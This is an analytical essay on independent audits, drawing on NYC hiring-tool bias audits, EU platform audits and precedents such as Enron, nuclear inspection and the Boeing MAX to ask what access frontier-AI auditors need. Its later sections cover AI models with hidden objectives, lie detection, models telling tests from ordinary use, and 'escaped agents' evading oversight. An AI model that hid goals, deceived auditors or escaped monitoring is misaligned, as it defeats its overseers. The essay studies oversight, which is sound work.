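The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors make these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

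Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The tool in the example falls below that threshold, but Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using it as long as the employer published the 0.75 ratio. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains the theory that publishing the ratios would let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would choose fairer tools to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant could cite a low ratio in court.

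This also gives an employer with a bad result a good reason to hide it. The researchers calculated that failing to comply could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

#### How many employers published an audit?

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as job seekers might. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students had found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

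The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, and outsiders cannot see how they make hiring decisions. Two companies could use the same software and only one need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have used no such tool, or posted a report where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report proves neither compliance nor a breach.

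The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

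#### What the ratios leave out

Even a ratio calculated in good faith can mislead if the auditor does not know every applicant's race and sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose that, in the example above, another 200 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 300 / 1,200 = 25%, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If the tool advanced them all, the selection rate for women would be 500 / 1,200, or about 42%. Men would then have the lower rate, and the ratio would be 0.96.

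Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of worst-case calculation on the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. These figures show how much the missing data could conceal, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

The auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if it sets a much higher passing score than the others. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot be used to assess the tool because they are the same on average for every group.

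The city left many of these choices to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers lease their tools. The software vendor holds the training data and the details of how the tool works, but the law's duties fall on the employer.

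#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reported that New York City had received only two complaints about hiring tools. That was weak evidence that employers were obeying Local Law 144, because complaints often got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer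 instead.

The department also did a poor job of reviewing the audits that companies published. Its staff reviewed 32 companies that had published an audit and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the data and with auditors' independence. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

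Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the city council that the law was hard to enforce because the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and because the mayor in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to acquire that expertise (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The Comptroller thought the law allowed the department to look for violations itself, but Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

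Enforcement may now improve because the department has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

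Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they moderate content, target advertising, protect children and manage "systemic risks" such as threats to democratic debate. The first audits covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend specific fixes and a timetable (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The platform then publishes a reply, as X (2025) did when it answered its auditor, BDO, article by article.

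Most platforms hired one of the four largest accounting firms. In the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X instead hired FTI Consulting.

The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and 18 of the 19 services got a negative result, according to KPMG. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (Stripchat, a pornography site).

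These results sound worse than they are, because KPMG's first-round count of negative results includes qualified opinions, in which the auditor objects only to particular points. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that few of them revealed many serious breaches. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

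#### Fourteen missing opinions

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on protecting children and assessing systemic risks. It argued that the Commission's ongoing investigation of Facebook might produce significant contrary evidence. The audit was therefore least informative about the regulator's main concerns.

Holznagel argues that the DSA does not allow auditors to skip these subjects, and notes that EY itself described Facebook as fully cooperative. FTI Consulting, by contrast, audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened a case about them, and reported seeing no evidence that they were robust. EY's caution is understandable, since a firm would look foolish if it approved a platform shortly before the Commission fined it, but EY could have given an opinion based on the evidence it had and warned that more might emerge.

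#### Who decides what "timely" means?

Many of the DSA's duties use words such as "timely" and "frequently", which someone has to define before an auditor can check compliance. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

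Facebook defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and a user who broke the rules "frequently" as one with at least seven violations in a year. Both definitions may be reasonable, but EY didn't say whether they were. An auditor who accepts the company's definitions checks only whether the company meets its own standard.

The problem is worse when a protection depends on how a term is defined. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with "reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had stated. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, and the auditor doesn't need to test whether Meta could tell that the user is a minor.

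#### No opinion on the algorithms

EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. They did inspect some code and settings. For example, EY checked that the factors in YouTube's recommendation system matched those that YouTube had published. But readers could not learn from EY's report whether the system promoted harmful videos.

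KPMG was more candid, admitting that it could not establish whether TikTok's options for changing recommendations had worked throughout the year, because it did not have evidence on every change TikTok had made to the system. Solarova and colleagues compared TikTok's report with those on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and found a worrying pattern. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not check something, while YouTube received a positive one for a method of identifying minors that EY called reasonably accurate without giving any figures. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may contain better evidence.

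They recommend that auditors set up simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. This would test the algorithm more directly than reading a company's documents, and would rely less on the company's explanations, which can be false. In earlier research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

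#### Did the Commission use the audits?

There is little public evidence that audit findings have influenced regulators, although the European Commission's rules state that they can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision". KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information under the DSA and 15 investigations, which it traces to the answers. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG does not link any of these cases to an audit report.

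Commission staff may have used the reports privately to decide what to ask. But the clearest public example of influence is that the Commission's investigations led auditors to withhold their opinions.

### The case for imperfect first rounds

Supporters of these laws can argue that a new kind of audit needs time to improve, and that early reports help people develop methods and build a public record. Some evidence supports this. Gerchick and colleagues turned New York's scattered audits into a public dataset, which let them identify the problem of missing applicants and recommend a standard format. In the EU, Facebook's definition of "timely" is now public, so anyone can argue that 72 hours is too long. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used the reports to compare how platforms let users disclose paid promotions.

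However, platforms struggled with many of the same DSA obligations in the second round of audits as in the first. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use hiring tools.

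### Which weaknesses would carry over to frontier developers?

Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid an audit by deciding that the law does not apply to them. Illinois uses fixed thresholds for training compute and revenue. People would notice a missing report because so few companies could meet those thresholds. A company close to the compute threshold could still dispute the count, since outsiders can only estimate how many operations it used in training.

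Vague criteria are a more serious problem, because an Illinois auditor will measure a developer against the developer's own framework, much as EY measured Facebook against Facebook's definitions. Auditors could do better than EY by stating in their reports how they interpret each promise in the framework.

An open investigation could also leave the same gap in an AI company's audit as it did in Facebook's. If the European Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents, the auditors might decline to give an opinion on how well the companies contain their models. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring auditors to give an opinion on every subject, including those under investigation.

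Frontier models also change during the year, as TikTok's recommendations did. An auditor who arrives in December cannot test how a safeguard worked in March unless the developer kept the old version and its records. The DSA auditors could at least examine a public product, but an AI developer may replace an internal model before anyone outside the company knows it existed.

Illinois avoids one of New York City's simplest mistakes by requiring developers to send the state a redacted copy of each audit report, so officials won't have to search company websites for them. But the city's staff had only 32 companies' audits to review and still missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found. A report on whether a developer controls its most dangerous models will be much harder to judge than a table of selection rates, and in Illinois these reports will go to an emergency management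 agency and the attorney general.

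## What do audits and inspections in other industries show?

New York City's law on hiring tools created no body to inspect the auditors, so many of their mistakes went unnoticed until a state review. Auditors of US public companies also had no independent inspector for almost 70 years. Congress required the audits in 1933 and 1934 but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) only in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Other industries rely on government inspectors who work on site, or let manufacturers and private certifiers carry out safety checks on the government's behalf.

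| Regime | What prompted it | What the examiner checks, and against what | Who pays | Access | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of US public companies | The stock market crash of 1929 | Yearly accounts, against accounting standards | The company | The company's books, within limits that managers could once set | Enron, 2001 |
| Resident nuclear inspectors in the US | The regulator's wish to see plants at work, then an accident in 1979 | Daily operation, against federal safety rules | Mostly plant owners, through fees | Continuous, on site | Corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor, 2002 |
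| US bank examiners | The creation of national banks in 1863 | Soundness and legal compliance, against the law and the examiners' judgement | Mostly banks, through fees | All records, by law | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
| Delegated approval of US aircraft | The regulator's shortage of engineers | Aircraft designs, against federal safety rules | The manufacturer | Complete, because the manufacturer's own staff do the checking | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 |
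| EU certifiers of medical devices | The EU's single market | Designs and quality systems, against EU law | The manufacturer | Mostly documents and visits announced in advance | PIP breast implants, 2010 |

### Company accounts before Enron

Many US companies hired auditors before any law required them to. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) studied the annual reports of 1,528 companies. The share with an auditor rose from less than 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933. The researchers estimate that the 1934 Act added at most eight percentage points, and they found no significant effect on the market value of the companies it forced to comply.

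After the 1929 crash, senators considered sending government auditors into companies. Arthur Carter, who spoke for the accountants, argued that private firms would do the job better. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress accepted his proposal. It also gave a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, power over accounting standards, but the agency left both accounting and auditing standards largely to the profession. In a 2007 speech, *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board traced many later scandals to that decision.

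An early audit failure came in 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose managers had invented about $20 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had neither checked the stock in the warehouses nor asked the supposed customers to confirm what they owed. Price Waterhouse replied that the profession treated these steps as optional and that McKesson's managers had told it to skip some. The company's president, who was leading the fraud, had set the audit's scope. Accountants made both steps standard in 1939, and from 1941 the SEC required auditors to describe the scope of their work and explain any normal procedure they left out. The White House accord on AI has no such rule, so a developer could limit its auditor's work much as McKesson's president did.

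Auditors also began to promise less. Bourveau and colleagues found that, in the years around the SEC's creation, auditors stopped vouching for a company's financial position and instead gave an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. In the terms used for AI audits, they moved from judging adequacy to judging compliance. The change sped up in 1932, after a court case against the auditor of a fraudulent company.

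New scandals in the 1970s led Congress to consider regulating auditors directly. To avoid this, the profession set up peer review, in which accounting firms examined one another's work. The SEC's chief accountant correctly predicted "mutual back scratching". In 25 years, peer review never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm. Reviewers too readily accepted that the faults they found were isolated, and they knew other firms would soon review them. The few groups that now assess AI developers would face the same temptation to be lenient if they had to review one another.

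### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh-largest public company in the US when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had been hiding debts and losses in off-the-books partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

Enron's auditor, Andersen, had ample access to the company. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes an "integrated audit", in which Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing and helped design its most complex transactions, so its auditors were checking their own colleagues' work. The firm charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships alone. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

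Andersen's staff recorded many misgivings about Enron's accounting but went along with it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, the firm removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors said they had heard nothing about this or about the auditors' concerns, but they had made little effort to look for problems. No audit committee member whom the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen, although the committee reviewed the firm's independence every year.

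Under the new arrangements inside AI companies, an embedded assessor can likewise learn a great deal and still stay silent if it depends on the company for money or future work. The White House accord is meant to prevent this by having auditors report to an independent committee of the board, which helps only if the committee's members want to hear bad news. Enron had such a committee, and the Senate subcommittee found that Enron's board knowingly allowed high-risk accounting.

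In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The firm then stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

### An inspector for the auditors

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) by 99 votes to 0 in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can punish them, and only firms registered with it may audit public companies. Auditors must keep their working papers for at least seven years, and a second qualified person must approve each audit report.

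Only two of the PCAOB's five full-time members may be accountants. Public companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so it doesn't have to ask the audit firms it inspects for donations, but the companies still pay their own auditors.

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its most serious ordinary finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts themselves may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

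| Firm | Inspected in 2023 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

At the four biggest firms together, the share of inspected audits with faults fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These audits have detailed standards and decades of practice behind them.

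#### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors relax?

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the latest fall is real. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the four firms' improvement had a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but not of this much larger one. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected, though he admits he is speculating about a confidential process.

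EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors also found a similarly low rate in 2020, long before the current board took office, when only 4% of the Deloitte audits they reviewed had deficiencies. The public evidence can't settle the matter, because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections secret. A regulator that publishes deficiency rates still has to convince people that it counts deficiencies honestly.

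Kramer's suspicion rests partly on the PCAOB's weak position. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, with 817 planned staff instead of 864 (*Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*). The board has approved $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 12% less than in 2025, but the SEC must still confirm that budget.

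The PCAOB has also become less aggressive. Disciplinary cases against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board now proposes to drop a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Congress had protected the PCAOB well from the accounting firms but much less well from politicians. The office that would license AI assessors under the FRONTIER Act would have even less protection, because it would sit inside the Commerce Department without secure funding.

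### Inspectors who stay on site

Every US nuclear power plant has at least two government inspectors who work there full-time. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 150 of these resident inspectors in 2022. It discourages them from socializing with plant employees and limits them to seven years at a plant, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

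Inspectors who work at a site full time can still fail to check the right things. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that nuclear plant operators said they had made but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had yet to verify. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

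The NRC is revising its rules and has changed how it oversees reactors. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the agency had properly considered the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight.

Amodei chose bank examiners as the precedent for Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. These examiners have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and can order it to change its practices, powers that METR's staff at Anthropic do not have.

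Examiners can still fail to use those powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors could not have known about the findings, because examination reports are confidential. Secrecy can prevent a panic over a problem the bank can still fix, but it also means the public must trust the supervisor. AI companies' customers would be in the same position as those depositors if only a regulator or a board saw the audit findings.

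### When the manufacturer helps approve its own product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner design, but the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's employees know the aircraft best, but their careers depend on the manufacturer.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of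 its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide what training pilots need.

An AI developer could make the same mistake without lying to anyone if it gives a model new tools or more training after an outside test, because the result may no longer apply. Delegation itself is harder to condemn, since flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who does the delegated work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

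Europe's system for medical devices uses outside certifiers called "notified bodies", which will also assess some high-risk AI systems. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents and the factory's quality system, and announced its visits in advance. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and its staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came.

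French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to check such records, test the devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs of trouble.

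PIP is the more worrying precedent for AI audits because the certifier was an outsider and the paperwork looked right. A developer could deceive its auditor by presenting a safer version of a model than the one it uses. The auditor would have to confirm that it was testing the model in use before it could rely much on the results.

### How long did each regime take?

The answer depends on which event counts as the trigger, and not every regime had a single one.

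- **US company accounts:** Compulsory audits came within five years of the 1929 crash. The PCAOB followed 68 years after the 1934 law, but only eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.
- **Nuclear plants:** A trial of resident inspectors began in 1974, and every operating site had one by 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Congress's own auditors reviewed the inspection programme in 1985.
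- **Banks:** Congress introduced examiners in 1863, together with the national banks. A 1991 law made government watchdogs review the supervision of banks whose failure proved very costly, 128 years later.
- **Aircraft:** The US began to require certificates in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. Congress tightened control of the manufacturers' delegates 26 months after the first MAX crash.
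- **Medical devices in the EU:** Certification became compulsory for most devices in 1998, under a law passed five years earlier. Stricter rules for certifiers came in 2013, three and a half years after the discovery of the PIP fraud, and a complete replacement of the law took effect in 2021.

Brundage and colleagues note that oversight of critical technologies often began only after major disasters. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are a partial exception, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the scheme in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the trial, in which two inspectors covered four sites. The accident sped up the scheme's expansion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, but at first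 it also slowed recruitment by drawing staff away. In September 1979, the NRC had 40 inspectors on site, against a goal of 49.

Oversight of auditors took longest to arrive where audits seemed to be working. Critics had explained the problems with peer review among audit firms by 1978, but Congress acted only after a famous company failed. By then, the long debate had given it a fairly good idea of what to build. Illinois is unusual in having required AI audits before any comparable disaster, but it has not provided for inspection of the auditors, which other industries also neglected.

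### Does the comparison with accounting hold?

Financial accounts describe a fixed period, so an audit's findings stay useful for months. An AI developer, however, may update a model every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Resident inspection may therefore suit a developer's fast-moving work better than a yearly audit, which would suit things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

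The lack of standards is a harder problem. An accountant can check a company's figures against detailed rules and find that it overstated its inventory by $20 million. But nobody has an accepted way to measure how safe a frontier model is, or an accepted threshold for how safe it should be.

Supporters of AI audits can reply that accountants didn't start with good standards either. Fritz (2012), in *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, says generally accepted accounting principles were "embryonic" when Congress made audits compulsory. From 1938 a committee of accountants issued advisory rules, but a company could use a different method if it persuaded some of the big accounting firms to accept it. The board that replaced the committee in 1959 often approved several methods for the same transaction. The US had no full-time body to set accounting standards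 until 1973, nearly 40 years after audits became compulsory. Audits helped to produce better rules in the meantime. For example, auditors had to check warehouses after the McKesson scandal.

This is a good argument for starting compliance audits of AI developers now. Auditors could learn which records to demand and which promises are too vague to check, and each failure would improve the next audit. But slow learning was tolerable in accounting because the failures caused financial losses. The audits proposed for AI concern risks of mass casualties, so there may not be 40 years to learn from failures.

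Accounting standards are also partly conventions. If accountants agree on one way to value inventory, investors can compare companies, even if another way would have been just as good. But agreement among auditors can't make a dangerous AI model safe, so standards for what counts as adequate will need to be based on evidence about what models do and how well safeguards work.

A precise target would not be enough by itself. In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That limit therefore did not apply to MCAS, the software that brought down two aircraft.

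## What access and methods would an auditor need?

An AI auditor who can only send questions to a finished model could miss a change as important as the one Boeing made to MCAS. The auditor would also need records of how the company trained the model, interviews with the people who decided to release it, and sometimes access to the model's inner workings. Even with this access, tests can rule out only fairly common failures, and recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

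### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor with black-box access can send a model queries and read its answers, but cannot see how it computes them. Most audits of leading models relied on black-box access in 2024, when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al.) argued that auditors needed more. White-box access, which covers the weights and internal computations, would let them attack the model more effectively, train it further and study how it works. "Outside-the-box" access would give them code, documentation and the company's own test results.

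*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published the same year, describes the strengths of queries, which produce evidence about the system itself rather than about what the company has written, work on any kind of model, and are easy for an auditor to repeat. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, so the two positions are compatible.

How much an auditor learns from queries depends on which version of the model answers them. A company can switch off its filters, show the chain of thought, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as black-box access and uses "grey-box" for partial access to the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible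 next word. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor might read that probability directly instead of asking tens of thousands of times. Grey-box access can also let the auditor train the model on new examples, which may bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

Most of a company's activity takes place outside the model, so an auditor of the whole company needs several kinds of evidence.

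| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | What the model does when asked, with or without safeguards | Rare failures and abilities the model hides |
| Model internals | Signs of deception or suppressed abilities | Anything the company does with its other models |
| Training records | Dangerous material the model learned from, and how much computing power each training run used | Runs that the company left out of the records |
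| Logs of internal deployment | What the company's own models may do, and whether they have got around oversight | Misbehavior that no monitor recorded |
| Security systems | Whether a thief could copy the weights | Weaknesses that nobody has found yet |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Board papers | What directors knew about a risk, and when | Warnings that never reached the board |

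Outsiders can easily misjudge a company's security, because the company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Documents alone can overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can point to the three documents that matter, or explain why a risk assessment changed the night before a launch.

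Auditors also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a much more capable model, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

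### How much does it help to look inside a model?

In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. This is good evidence that deeper access can matter, but the experiment involved only a few teams and the successful one had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much each helped.

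Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure separately how much access, data and compute help an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. They scored the networks trained to detect lies by the probability that one would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

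Lie detectors for four language models improved most with access to the internal layer closest to the output. With that layer and 100 example conversations, they scored 0.92 on average. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

In another task, the auditor had to detect a dishonest company that answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Detectors that saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they used, and internal access helped considerably. Internal access barely helped detectors estimate whether a model treated two groups equally, because the answers already contain that information.

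Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could let auditors run more queries. Such a trade seems reasonable for a bias audit but not for an audit of a company that might cheat.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data often made the lower score slightly worse. The training examples came from models that the researchers had told to lie. An auditor of a frontier model would be looking for deception that nobody had asked for, and might have no examples of it.

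### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's access also affects how much they have to take on trust, which Brundage and colleagues use to define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states |
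| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing power, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
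| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

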